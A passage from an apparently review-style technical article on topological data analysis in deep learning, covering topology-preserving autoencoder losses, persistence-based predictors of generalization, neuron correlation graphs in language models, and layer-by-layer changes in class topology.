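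The topology of the spheres probably does not explain this success. H0 does not record whether one piece lies inside another, and no arrangement of points in a plane can preserve the topology of a 100-dimensional sphere. The batches had only 28 points, about 14 from the outer sphere and one or two from each inner one, so a single batch could hardly show ten clusters. The information must have come largely from the lengths of particular edges. Moor and colleagues also tried H1 in preliminary experiments and found that it only increased the running time.

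The results were closer on photographs and digits. The topological autoencoder preserved density better than PCA on MNIST, but about equally well on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Moor and colleagues do not claim that it helps with classification, and they point out that preserving topology can conflict with separating classes. If one class surrounds another, a classifier needs a closed boundary when the network preserves that arrangement, but a straight line could be enough if the network is allowed to change it.

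### Adding loops, and a baseline without topology

Trofimov and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Topology-Preserving Data Representations*, replaced the tree-based loss with representation topology divergence (RTD), which measures how differently two sets of matched points connect as the threshold rises. Their loss is

½‖X − X_rec‖² + λ RTD(X, Z),

where X_rec is the reconstruction of the input X, and Z is the set of latent codes. RTD covers loops as well as connected pieces, and it changes continuously as the points move, which avoids the jumps in the topological autoencoder's loss. It also takes far more computation. *RTD-Lite* (2025) describes a faster substitute that performs slightly worse on artificial data but removes the need to begin training with the reconstruction loss alone.

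Cheret, Létourneau and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Matching Autoencoders*, tested whether any of this machinery is necessary. Their alternative penalizes differences between all pairwise distances in a batch of b points:

(1/b²) Σ (‖zi − zj‖ − ‖ri − rj‖)².

Here zi is a latent code and ri is the corresponding input or a reference version of it, such as its leading principal components. The stability theorem gives a reason to expect this to work, because small changes in every distance can cause only small changes in the barcode. But the penalty controls only the average squared change, so a few badly distorted pairs could still alter the barcode.

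On the nested spheres, this penalty put the ten clusters inside the outer one and left a visible gap between them, which neither topological method did. When the reference was a PCA projection, this took about 80 components; two were not enough. Nesting had been the most striking result in favor of topological autoencoders, but it requires only accurate distances.

Cheret and colleagues then compared nine methods on 15 data sets, again with two-dimensional latent codes. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best. The H0 and H1 columns compare the barcodes of the inputs and the latent codes by Wasserstein distance.

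| Method | Overall distances | Local neighborhoods | H0 | H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | 2.60 | 4.53 | 5.27 | 4.73 |
| Topological autoencoder | 3.73 | 2.80 | 5.80 | 6.73 |
| RTD autoencoder | 3.20 | 3.87 | 5.00 | 7.13 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 7.33 | 5.20 | 3.87 | 3.67 |

The distance penalty has an advantage in the first column because that column measures nearly what the penalty optimizes. Its difference from RTD was still not statistically significant, either there or for local neighborhoods, where the topological autoencoder ranked best.

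The last two columns are more surprising, because the ordinary autoencoder ranked above both topological methods on barcode similarity, even though those methods train on barcodes. The differences across methods were significant for H1 but not for H0. The ordinary autoencoder may not have preserved the right loops, since a Wasserstein distance ignores which points form each loop. Cheret and colleagues also tuned every method for density and limited the topological methods to batches of 64 on the large image sets, which may have hurt them.

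The difference in training time was much clearer. Training with the distance penalty took about as long as training an ordinary autoencoder, while RTD was roughly 100 times slower. PCA is also hard to beat when the latent space has more than two dimensions. As Cheret and colleagues note, it preserved overall distances better than the RTD autoencoder in Trofimov's own experiments, starting at 16 dimensions for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10. Newer variants of RTD may not change this much. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) introduces a symmetric form but does not predict a large improvement over the others as an autoencoder loss.

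### Chosen shapes and larger models

A topological loss can also impose a shape that the data may not have. *Topologically Regularized Data Embeddings* (2022) describes losses that favor clusters, branches or circles. For a circle, the loss falls as the most prominent loop in the embedding grows. This loss is useful when something independent, such as a known daily cycle, gives reason to expect a circle, but a circle found after such training is not evidence that the original data contained one.

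Researchers have recently begun to apply topological losses to large pretrained models. *Topology-Aware CLIP Few-Shot Learning* (2025) uses RTD to adapt CLIP, a model that links images with text, from a few labeled examples. *Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses H0 in two stages of language-model training. The loss shapes how the model's internal activations move from the prompt to the answer when it learns from example answers, and from the rejected answer to the preferred one when it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Since H0 reduces to the edges of a spanning tree here too, the matched baseline would directly penalize distances between the same activations.

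## Predicting generalization from correlations between neurons, 2019 onward

The topological losses in the last section mostly treat each input as a point. Researchers can also treat each neuron as a point, and place two neurons close together when they respond similarly to the same data. They have used the resulting barcodes mainly to estimate a network's generalization gap (its training accuracy minus its test accuracy) without a test set. Some of the estimates are good, but the networks in the most thorough study differ in depth, and depth alone affects the gap. Nobody has shown that a barcode predicts the gap better than the average correlation between neurons does.

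### Neurons as points

To build a functional graph, one runs a network on a data set, records every neuron's activations, and sets the distance between neurons u and v to

d(u, v) = 1 − |corr(u, v)|.

Neurons that always rise and fall together, or always move in opposite directions, are at distance 0. Uncorrelated neurons are at distance 1. Two neurons can be close even if they are in different layers and have no connection between them.

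Suppose three neurons have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so their distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The closest pair merges at 0.1 and the third neuron joins at 0.5, so the H0 deaths are 0.1 and 0.5. The last edge enters at 0.8 and completes a triangle that fills at once, so there is no loop. If the weakest correlation rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the average would rise from 0.53 to 0.60, but the H0 deaths would stay the same.

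These distances break the triangle inequality, because 0.8 is more than 0.1 + 0.5, but a Vietoris–Rips filtration doesn't require the inequality. Using √(1 − corr²) instead would satisfy it and add the edges in the same order.

A loop requires at least four neurons. Suppose two neurons carry uncorrelated signals a and b with equal variance, and two more carry a + b and a − b. Each of the first two has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each of the last two, and the remaining pairs are uncorrelated. H1 then has a bar from 0.29 to 1. The four neurons contain only two independent signals, so PCA would find the same structure. A loop in a functional graph is therefore not evidence of nonlinear structure.

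### Estimating test error without test data

In *What Does It Mean to Learn in Deep Networks?* (2019), Corneanu and three co-authors used functional graphs to study when a network's learning carries over to unseen examples, and to detect adversarial attacks. They tracked loops and voids in the graph during training. Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, turned this into a numerical estimate. They represented each convolutional filter by its average output, computed H1, and reduced the barcode to two numbers. Life is the average length of the bars, and midlife is the average of their midpoints. The estimate is a straight-line fit:

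gap ≈ c1 · life + c2 · midlife + c3.

For object recognition, they used AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 and three small networks with two, four and six convolutional layers. They trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and part of ImageNet, using 30%, 50% or all of the available data to vary the gap. Across all their tasks, life had an average correlation of −0.76 with the gap, and midlife 0.82. The result for life resembles the link between long loops and test accuracy in convolutional filters.

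Corneanu and colleagues held out one trained network at a time and estimated its test performance. Their estimates were off by an average of 8.45 percentage points for object recognition, 5.52 for recognizing facial movements, and 4.60 for labeling every pixel of an image. They call this as accurate as using a labeled test set, but a test set of only 1,000 images has a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

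Holding out an entire data set is a more realistic test, because someone with new data won't know the gaps of other networks trained on it. In that test, the predicted gaps for object recognition were off by an average of about 10.5 points over 16 combinations of network and data set. The error reached 22.5 points for the four-layer network on CIFAR-100. The paper doesn't compare these results with those of any simpler predictor, such as one that always outputs the average gap.

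### A competition and its networks

A public collection of trained networks later made comparisons easier. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict generalization. Each entry was a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger generalization gap. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) explains that because the networks had nearly equal training losses, ranking them by gap is essentially the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

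A program could predict the gap just by detecting how deep a network is, so the organizers scored entries by conditional mutual information. This score compares pairs of networks and measures how much an entry's ordering reveals about the true ordering when settings such as depth are known. The organizers picked the winners using four hidden collections of networks.

In *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022), Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues used two of the public collections. Task 1 has 96 networks similar to VGG, trained on CIFAR-10. Task 2 has 54 networks with another convolutional design, "network in network", trained on SVHN. Within each task, the networks differ in depth, dropout, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and those in Task 1 also differ in width.

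The full functional graphs were too large to compute H1, so the team computed correlations on 2,000 training images and sampled 3,000 neurons, favoring those with the largest activations. They repeated the sampling to get 20 persistence diagrams per network and averaged the resulting summaries by bootstrapping (repeated resampling). They then fitted a linear regression on half of the networks to predict the generalization gap and tested it on the other half, using five random splits.

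The table gives R² on the test networks. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than guessing the average gap, and a negative value is worse. The other three rows are regressions on measures from the competition's winning teams. Interpex measured how consistently a network's activations group by class, Always Generalize measured the network's robustness to altered images, and BrAIn used a graph built from the network's activations.

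| Predictor | Task 1 (CIFAR-10) | Task 2 (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence summaries | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Interpex | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Always Generalize | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| BrAIn | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The persistence summaries came second on both tasks, significantly behind Always Generalize on Task 1 but not significantly behind Interpex on Task 2. These results are respectable, but the comparison favors topology in two ways.

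The first advantage is that Ballester and colleagues chose a different summary for each of the two topological scores, picking from 33 candidates by the same test scores that they report. The Task 1 model used the averages and standard deviations of births and deaths, plus their squares, for both H0 and H1. The Task 2 model used only the averages and standard deviations for H1, a summary that scored 0.37 on Task 1.

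The topological models also had more inputs. The Task 1 model, which was fitted to 48 networks, had 12 inputs that could vary, whereas each competition entry supplied a single number. A straight-line fit can underrate an entry whose number ranks the networks well but isn't proportional to the gap.

### Depth and the average correlation

When Ballester and colleagues plotted the gap against the average H0 or H1 death, the networks clustered by depth. Task 1's networks split into those with one and those with three convolutional blocks, and Task 2's into those with 6, 9 and 12 layers. They note that depth strongly influences the gap. Much of a regression's R² could therefore come from depth, which is known from the architecture. The paper doesn't include the obvious baseline, a regression on the number of layers.

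Among networks of the same depth, those with higher average deaths and a smaller spread of deaths tended to have smaller generalization gaps. This pattern is more informative than the overall R², but it comes from looking at plots, without a separate score for each depth. Mežnar and Škrlj (2020) combined simple metrics with properties of the architecture in *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning*, and finished eighth in the competition under a scoring rule designed to discount depth.

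The studies also disagree on the direction of the effect. Ballester's team found that later deaths went with smaller generalization gaps, while Corneanu's found that larger midlives went with larger gaps. This may be because the studies varied different things. It may also be because Corneanu's printed formula uses the correlation itself as the distance, which would connect the least correlated neurons first, although the text describes connecting the most correlated ones first. If the program followed the formula, both studies would link weaker correlations to smaller gaps.

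The results suggest that long-lived holes matter little here. Averages and standard deviations of births and deaths predicted the generalization gap best, while the ten longest bars did poorly on both tasks and persistent entropy did poorly on Task 2. If all correlations in a network became weaker, every birth above zero and every death would come later, so these averages partly measure how correlated the neurons are overall. For H0, the average death is exactly one minus the average absolute correlation along the spanning tree.

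Jin, Yi and Huang (2022), in *Neuronal Correlation*, measured the average absolute correlation between neurons in the layer before the output. Generalization error rose as this average rose from about 0.22 to 0.32 and 0.40 across three settings, and a second activation function gave a similar pattern. They tested very few networks and did not compare the average with a barcode, so their results don't show whether it predicts generalization as well as a barcode does.

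Effective rank, which estimates how many directions account for most of the variation in a matrix, is another natural candidate. It is exactly 2 for the correlation matrix of the four neurons that carry a, b, a + b and a − b. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (2021) found that the effective rank of the weights was among the most reliable predictors throughout training. *Flatness After All?* (2025) uses a softened rank of the Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive a network's predictions are to small changes in its weights. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the generalization gap. Neither result concerns the effective rank of activations or comes from a comparison with persistence summaries on the same networks.

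Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) ran the closest check, a training experiment, in *Decorrelating neurons using persistence*. They trained three fully connected networks on MNIST and eight VGG-like networks on CIFAR-10, and tested three penalties. The first raised the sum of the H0 deaths, which weakens the correlations along the spanning tree. The second raised the average of these deaths and reduced their spread. The third lowered the average absolute correlation over all pairs of the same neurons.

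On CIFAR-10, average test accuracy was 69.2% and 69.5% with the two tree penalties, 68.2% with the average-correlation penalty and 67.9% with no penalty. Over all 11 networks, the second tree penalty was significantly better than the average-correlation penalty (p = 0.036), but the first was not (p = 0.159). The MNIST networks reached only 50% to 93% accuracy, far below the usual 99%, so their results are weak evidence.

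This experiment suggests that the strongest correlations matter more than the average. However, it doesn't show that the tree is necessary, since a penalty on each neuron's single strongest correlation would also target strong correlations. It also tests a way of training networks rather than a way of predicting their generalization gaps. None of these studies includes the direct test, which would add the average correlation, the effective rank of the activations and the number of layers to Ballester's regression, with the same networks and splits.

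Other methods may be better than persistence summaries if the only goal is to predict generalization. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) measures a network's accuracy on test images made by an image generator. On competition tasks with CIFAR-10 or VGG-like networks, this method beat all three winning entries by a large margin. It doesn't explain why a network generalizes, but persistence summaries don't clearly explain this either.

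### Correlation graphs in language models

Recent work on large models uses the correlation graph without persistent homology. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compute the correlations between the neurons of one layer over the tokens of a single text, and call this pattern of correlations "topology". They train a probe on the whole correlation matrix to predict the model's perplexity, which is high when the model predicts the text poorly. The table gives R² on held-out texts from a set of about 10,000 per model.

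| Model | Activations, linear probe | Activations, small network | Correlations, linear probe | Correlations, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

With only the strongest 1% of correlations, R² was still above 0.6. The approach also worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

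These differences are large, but the baseline had a much smaller input. An activation vector from GPT-2 has 768 numbers, while the correlation matrix has 294,528 distinct ones and combines information from every token. A fairer baseline would predict the loss at each token from that token's activations and then average the predictions. Text length could also contribute, since the texts ranged from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Correlations computed from fewer tokens are noisier, and models usually predict better with more context.

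The results also don't show that a barcode would help. A layer's barcode depends only on its distances, so it contains no information that the correlation matrix lacks. The barcode could still be useful as a compact summary when there are few training examples, but Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

They also looked for hubs, the neurons with the highest total correlation with the rest of the layer. Nearly 40 of the top 50 were hubs for every text. Setting the top 1% of hubs in a middle layer to zero reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 45% to 70% in five Qwen2.5 models. Removing random neurons reduced accuracy by less than 1%, and removing the most active neurons did less damage than removing the hubs. A neuron's total correlation is its average correlation multiplied by a constant, so a simple statistic is enough to find the hubs.

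*Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models* (He, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three models that process images and text. It compared a linear probe with a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of the correlation graph. The graph network was more accurate in 15 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, although several accuracies on the harder benchmarks were only around 30%. Both probes used the correlation graph, so the comparison doesn't show whether correlations are more informative than activations.

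He and colleagues compared the graph network with two text-only baselines for detecting hallucinated answers. The network reached 79% to 91% accuracy, compared with 65% to 66% for averaged word embeddings and 50% to 64% for text length. Simple features of the wording are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a probe on the raw activations might do as well.

The team also intervened on a pair of strongly correlated neurons. Replacing one neuron's activations with the other's did little harm, replacing them with random values did more, and replacing them with the other's activations with the sign reversed did the most. The model thus depends on the sign of the correlation, but the functional graph's distance discards the sign by using the absolute value.

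## How the topology of a class changes from layer to layer, 2020 onward

Another line of work follows one class of inputs through every layer of a trained classifier. In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) claimed that the network simplifies the class layer by layer, so that a shape with many pieces and holes becomes a single piece without holes. They also claimed that ReLU networks do this faster than hyperbolic tangent (tanh) networks, and that deep networks spread the simplification over more layers. Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. Classes do come to look simpler when measured by distances between activations, but much of that change is geometric, and the topology itself seems to change more slowly.

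### Discs, linked rings and nested spheres

Naitzat and colleagues built three two-class data sets so that they would know the correct Betti numbers in advance, and they tracked one class in each.

| Data set | Tracked class | Other class | β0, β1, β2 of the tracked class |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-I | Nine discs in the plane | A larger disc with nine holes, which surrounds them | 9, 0, 0 |
| D-II | Nine solid rings | Nine more rings, each linked with one of the first nine | 9, 9, 0 |
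| D-III | Nine hollow spheres | A larger sphere around each one and a ball inside it | 9, 0, 9 |

They trained at least 30 networks of each design, with four to ten layers and up to 50 neurons per layer. The activation functions were ReLU, tanh and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.2 where ReLU sets them to zero. Every network classified all its training points correctly and misclassified about 0.01% of new ones, so differences in accuracy can't explain differences in topology.

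Choosing a distance was the hard part. Each layer stretches some regions and shrinks others, so the same Euclidean threshold would mean different things in different layers. Naitzat and colleagues used a distance that depends only on which points are neighbors:

1. Link each point to its k nearest neighbors in the layer.
2. Define the distance between two points as the smallest number of links on a path between them.
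3. Build a Vietoris–Rips complex at a fixed threshold and compute its Betti numbers.

They picked k and the threshold so that the Betti numbers computed for the input data matched the known ones, then kept both values for every layer. They used k = 14 for the discs and k = 35 for the other two data sets. The threshold was 2.5 for all three, which joins points up to two links apart.

Doubling all the activations doesn't affect this distance. It also makes β0 easy to compute, because at any threshold of one link or more, β0 is the number of separate pieces of the neighbor graph. The results for the nine discs therefore don't require homology, though the loops of D-II and the voids of D-III do.

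### How the Betti numbers fell

In ten-layer networks, β0 for the nine discs fell fastest with ReLU, and the pattern was similar across training runs. With tanh, β0 fell more slowly and less consistently, and it sometimes rose between layers. The linked rings were the hardest to simplify, and some of their loops remained for many layers, especially with tanh. In a smaller example, a ReLU network with three neurons per layer learned to pick out five discs in a square. Its β0 values from layer 2 to layer 8 were 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1.

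When Naitzat and colleagues removed layers, the drop in Betti numbers became concentrated in the last few. Deeper networks spread the drop more evenly, but their first layers still changed mostly the geometry. Width mattered less than depth. On the discs, narrow networks simplified the topology faster than wide ones, and a bottleneck layer of three neurons forced a large drop in Betti numbers. On the other two data sets, networks with 15 and 50 neurons per layer gave almost the same results.

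The tests on real data used handwritten digits (MNIST), pulsar signals, banknotes and faults in electric motors. The networks had ten layers of ten neurons and reached 95% to 98% test accuracy. Naitzat and colleagues reduced each MNIST image to its first 50 principal components and tracked the class of images showing the digit 0. The table gives β0 + β1 + β2 at three thresholds.

| Activation function | Threshold | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
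|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 356 | 145 | 30 | 9 |
| Tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 182 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 106 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 1.5, the total falls from 525 to 1 in the ReLU network. At 3.5, the input is already as simple as it can be, and the total changes only in the tanh network, where it increases.

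Many of the 525 features at the input could also come from sparse sampling rather than from the shape of handwritten zeros. If the thresholds count links in a neighbor graph, as they do for the synthetic data, then β0 is the same at all three. The total at 3.5 is 1, so β0 must be 1 at the input. The digit is therefore already in one piece there, and the other 524 features are loops and voids that vanish once points three links apart are joined.

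The results were broadly similar on the other three data sets. On banknotes, for example, β1 and β2 fell to zero with both activation functions, but the genuine notes ended as one piece with ReLU and as two with tanh.

### Is ReLU faster because it can fold?

Naitzat and colleagues explained the difference between ReLU and tanh with a topological argument. ReLU sends every negative number to zero, so it can collapse a whole region to a point. Tanh is a homeomorphism onto its range, meaning it is continuous and has a continuous inverse, so it can't merge two pieces or fill a hole. They attributed the simplification they did see with tanh to rounding. In single precision, for instance, a computer rounds tanh(x) to exactly 1 when x is above about 9, so different large inputs become equal.

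The argument ignores the weight matrix, which multiplies the layer's input before tanh is applied and can merge points by itself. For example, adding two coordinates sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the same number, and no later step can separate them. *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations* (Beshkov and Einevoll, 2024) gives the condition for a linear map to preserve topology. If a shape lies in m-dimensional space and cannot fit in fewer dimensions, the map preserves its topology exactly when the map's rank (the number of independent directions in its output) is at least m. A shape that needs fewer dimensions than the space around it can often survive a projection. A flat disc tilted in 15-dimensional space, for instance, can usually be projected onto a plane without any two of its points meeting.

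This condition makes the tanh results on the discs rather puzzling. Those networks widen from 2 dimensions to 15, stay at 15, and narrow to 2 only at the end. A square matrix of trained weights will almost always have full rank, so in exact arithmetic the class should keep its topology until the last layer. Any earlier fall in β0 must come from rounding or changes in distance that appear as a merger in the neighbor graph. In the MNIST networks, by contrast, the first layer goes from 50 dimensions to 10, so it can merge points with any activation function.

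Leaky ReLU is a bigger problem for the explanation because it is also a homeomorphism. Multiplying the negative outputs by 5 undoes it exactly. It also doesn't level off for large inputs, so rounding should matter much less than it does for tanh. Yet it simplified the digit 0 much faster than tanh did, which the ability to fold can't explain. The reason may be that its sharp bend squeezes some regions far more than others, changing which points are neighbors.

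Low rank lets ReLU networks merge points, and they seem to use this after training. Beshkov and Einevoll trained a network with layers of 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 100 neurons on MNIST. Before training, the average rank of the map around a test image was about half the width of the layer. After training, it was close to 7. Published estimates of how many dimensions the digits occupy range from 7 to 13, so Beshkov and Einevoll could not say exactly where the topology changed.

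They also trained networks on a function of 20 variables, using both versions that took only a few values and a continuous version. They counted active neurons, because fewer than 20 active neurons guarantees a rank below 20. Training lowered the average count when the function took two or three values, which resembles classification, and raised it for the continuous version. The loss of rank therefore seems to depend on the task.

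### Why activation landscapes gave a different answer

Wheeler, Bouza and Bubenik reached a different conclusion in *Activation Landscapes* (2021). They summarized each layer's barcode as a persistence landscape and found that topological complexity often rises with training and does not fall with each layer.

The two studies are partly compatible, because complexity could rise during training and still fall from layer to layer in the trained network, which is the only network that Naitzat and colleagues examined. They do conflict over whether each layer simplifies the data, and the MNIST results are mixed on that too. With tanh and a threshold of 2.5, for example, the total rose from 1 at layer 3 to 14 at layer 5.

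The distances were also different. Wheeler and co-authors divided the Euclidean distances in each layer by the largest one, according to *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (Shaw, Li and colleagues, 2026). This puts all layers on the same scale but makes the result sensitive to outliers. If one point moves far enough away to double the largest distance, every bar among the other points becomes half as long. The neighbor graph would hardly change, since the outlier would still link to its k nearest neighbors.

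The threshold and the summary matter just as much. Suppose a class consists of two tight clusters, and a layer widens the gap between them from 0.2 to 0.5 of the largest distance. At a threshold of 0.1, β0 is 2 before and after. At a threshold of 0.3, it rises from 1 to 2. A persistence landscape shows the gap as a peak half the gap's size, so the peak rises from 0.1 to 0.25. If the same layer also removed 500 tiny loops, β1 at a small threshold would fall sharply while the main peak in the landscape grew.

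The results also depend on whether the point cloud contains one class or all of them. When a network separates its classes, the persistence bars that represent the gaps between them get longer, even while each class contracts. Determining how much of the disagreement comes from measurement would require applying both methods to the same networks and points.

### Counting only what the network glues together

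*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (Beshkov, 2025) defines the topology of a representation without using distances between activations. The method glues together inputs that a network sends to exactly the same output, then counts the holes in the resulting shape, called a quotient space.

This works because a ReLU network is continuous. A continuous map can change the topology of a closed and bounded data set only by gluing points together, that is, by sending different points to the same place.

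A ReLU network can glue two inputs together, meaning map them to the same point, in only two ways. The network divides its input space into linear regions, which are convex and flat-sided, each corresponding to one pattern of active and inactive neurons. Within each region, it applies a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). If two glued inputs lie in the same region, the matrix there has rank lower than the input dimension. If they lie in different regions, the images of those regions overlap.

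A network with one input shows how an overlap happens:

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x).

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. Suppose the data fill the intervals [−2, −1] and [1, 2], so β0 = 2. The two hidden neurons send 1.5 to (1.5, 0) and −1.5 to (0, 1.5), which leaves the intervals on separate axes. Adding the neurons' outputs then sends both points to 1.5 and both intervals to [1, 2], so β0 falls to 1. The intervals merge in this sum, after the ReLU step. Beshkov proved that a single ReLU layer never creates an overlap between regions, because its outputs show which neurons are active.

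A network might instead bend a straight segment into an arc of a circle of radius 1, leaving a gap of 0.1 between the ends. No two inputs share an output, so the arc has the topology of a segment and no loop. But a Vietoris–Rips filtration on closely spaced points from the arc gives an H1 bar from 0.1 to about 1.73, almost the same bar as a closed circle sampled every 0.1. In one of the networks Beshkov trained to draw curves, the ends of the curve came close together, and persistent homology wrongly showed a loop there, while quotient homology did not.

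The practical method has four steps:

1. Find the linear regions that contain data.
2. For a data point p in one region, search each other region for a point x with Φ(x) = Φ(p), where Φ is the network up to the chosen layer. Linear programming, a standard way of solving linear constraints, can do this exactly.
3. Group all the points that these matches connect.
4. Set the distances within each group to zero, recompute shortest paths among the inputs, and calculate the barcode.

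The last step still needs a distance, but this distance is between inputs, whose shape may be easier to know than that of a hidden layer.

This procedure finds overlaps and ignores low rank. Beshkov proved that ignoring it is safe if the data in each linear region form a convex set. In that case,

H_k(Φ(M)) ≅ H_k(M/O),

where M is the shape of the data and O stands for the overlaps. The reason is that the points of a convex set that a low-rank map sends to one place are themselves a convex set, such as a segment, and shrinking a segment to a point neither creates nor destroys a hole.

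Without convexity, the method can miss a change. If a whole ring lies inside one region and the network flattens it onto a line, its loop disappears, but the method finds no overlap between regions. This is less likely in larger networks, which have more and smaller regions. Beshkov also notes that convexity is stricter than necessary, since it is enough that each collapsed set can shrink to a point.

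### A slower decline

Beshkov repeated the experiments on the discs, rings and spheres with 30 ReLU networks for each data set. He reproduced the fast fall in Betti numbers with the neighbor graph and persistent homology, but the numbers fell more slowly for all three shapes when he used quotient homology. Regions of low rank were rare, so ignoring them probably had little effect. He concluded that early layers twist the data until features seem to disappear, while the actual topology changes much more gradually.

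Beshkov describes the original study as showing a rapid fall in the first layers, but Naitzat and colleagues wrote that the first layers mostly change geometry and that topology changes later. Their explanation therefore needs less correction than his description suggests. His experiment does show that the two methods give different answers for the same networks.

One would also expect a slow decline from counting dimensions. Two flat patches in 15-dimensional space usually don't intersect, just as two lines in a room usually don't. They are likely to overlap only if the layer is narrow, or if most neurons are inactive and both patches land in the same small subspace. In another experiment, with concentric spheres, overlaps appeared in the plotted network only at the last layer, which had two outputs. Training increased the number of overlapping regions for two- and three-dimensional spheres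 but made them smaller.

A later layer can pull apart two points that are close together, but no later layer can separate points with identical activations, so quotient homology records a permanent loss of information. In noisy data, however, a gap much smaller than the noise may be effectively closed, and a method that looks for exact equality would still count the points as separate.

The method checks only regions that contain sampled data, so it misses gluing that involves any other region. It can also report gluing that never happens in the data, because the matching point x must lie in the right region but need not be a possible input. Among ten additional curves, Beshkov points out one missed gluing and a second, arguable one.

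The method is also limited by computation, because the number of linear programs grows with the square of the number of data points. Beshkov reduced the number by skipping pairs that were far apart, but still had to use smaller samples than the original study for two of the shapes. The method also requires a good estimate of the topology of the inputs, which nobody has for photographs. It applies only to piecewise-linear networks, so it can't be used to settle the comparison between ReLU and tanh.

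### Does a class have to become simple?

Petri and Leitão raised a more basic objection in 2020, which Beshkov summarizes. They argued that the topology of the decision boundary matters, rather than the topology of each class. The last layer of a classifier is linear, so it needs only a flat boundary between the classes. A straight line can separate two rings lying side by side, although each ring still has a hole.

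Concentric circles are a good test case because no straight line separates them. A network can fold the plane with the map (x, y) → (|x|, |y|), which turns both circles into quarter arcs that a line can separate. It can also add a third coordinate, x² + y², which lifts the outer circle above the inner one so that a flat plane fits between them. Both circles then keep their holes. Naitzat and colleagues illustrate both methods. Their networks for the disc data usually had 15 neurons per layer for two-dimensional inputs, which left plenty of extra dimensions for the second method.

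Real networks often compress each class more than a linear classifier requires. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, in which continued training draws the final activations of each class toward the class average. Beshkov presents this reduction of each class to something like a point as a reply to the objection.

The reply is only partly convincing, because neural collapse mainly concerns distances. A ring that shrinks to a thousandth of its size still has a hole, and its topology changes only if points meet. Comparing the variance within classes with the variance between them is enough to detect collapse. Uniform shrinkage wouldn't change the neighbor graph, since every point would keep the same neighbors, so a fall in the graph's Betti numbers is evidence of something other than collapse.

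Linear probes trained on each layer would be the natural baseline for the original question, because they directly measure how well the network has separated the classes by that layer. If the Betti numbers fell at the same layers as the probes' errors, they would add little information. A fall at other layers would need a separate explanation.

### Networks that can also run backward

Shaw and colleagues asked whether simplification happens in predictive coding networks, where each layer predicts the activations of the layer below and the activations settle as the prediction errors shrink. These networks can also generate an input that matches a class fixed at the top layer, and for this it helps to keep information that an ordinary classifier could discard.

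They measured when simplification happens with a center of mass. If B(ℓ) is the Betti number at layer ℓ, and Δ(ℓ) is the amount by which B(ℓ) falls below its lowest earlier value, then

COM = Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ).

If β0 is 9, 9, 5 and 1 at layers 0 to 3, it drops by 4 at both layer 2 and layer 3, so the COM is 2.5. The COM would still be 2.5 if β0 rose back to 9 at layer 4, because the formula ignores increases. It therefore describes when the topology simplifies but can't show whether the simplification lasts.

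On the nine discs, predictive coding networks with eight hidden layers simplified the class 3.6 layers later, on average, than ordinary networks with the same design and accuracy. Predictive coding networks simplified it later for every architecture and activation function. Smaller networks simplified earlier than larger ones, with rank correlations between size and COM of 0.72 to 0.79. Designs that simplified later also reconstructed inputs more accurately (a correlation of −0.58 between COM and reconstruction error).

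Shaw and colleagues suggest that merging pieces early destroys information needed for reconstruction. This is plausible, but network size could separately cause both later simplification and better reconstruction. The neighbor graph also can't distinguish pieces that have merged from pieces that are close, and only a true merger makes reconstruction impossible. Quotient homology would be a better test if someone could adapt it to these networks.

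The comparison with ordinary networks used only the synthetic discs. Shaw and colleagues found that β0 also fell across the layers of predictive coding networks on MNIST. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and focused on 0.2 and 0.3 because the trends were hard to see at other thresholds.

### Unfamiliar images, layer selection and class separation

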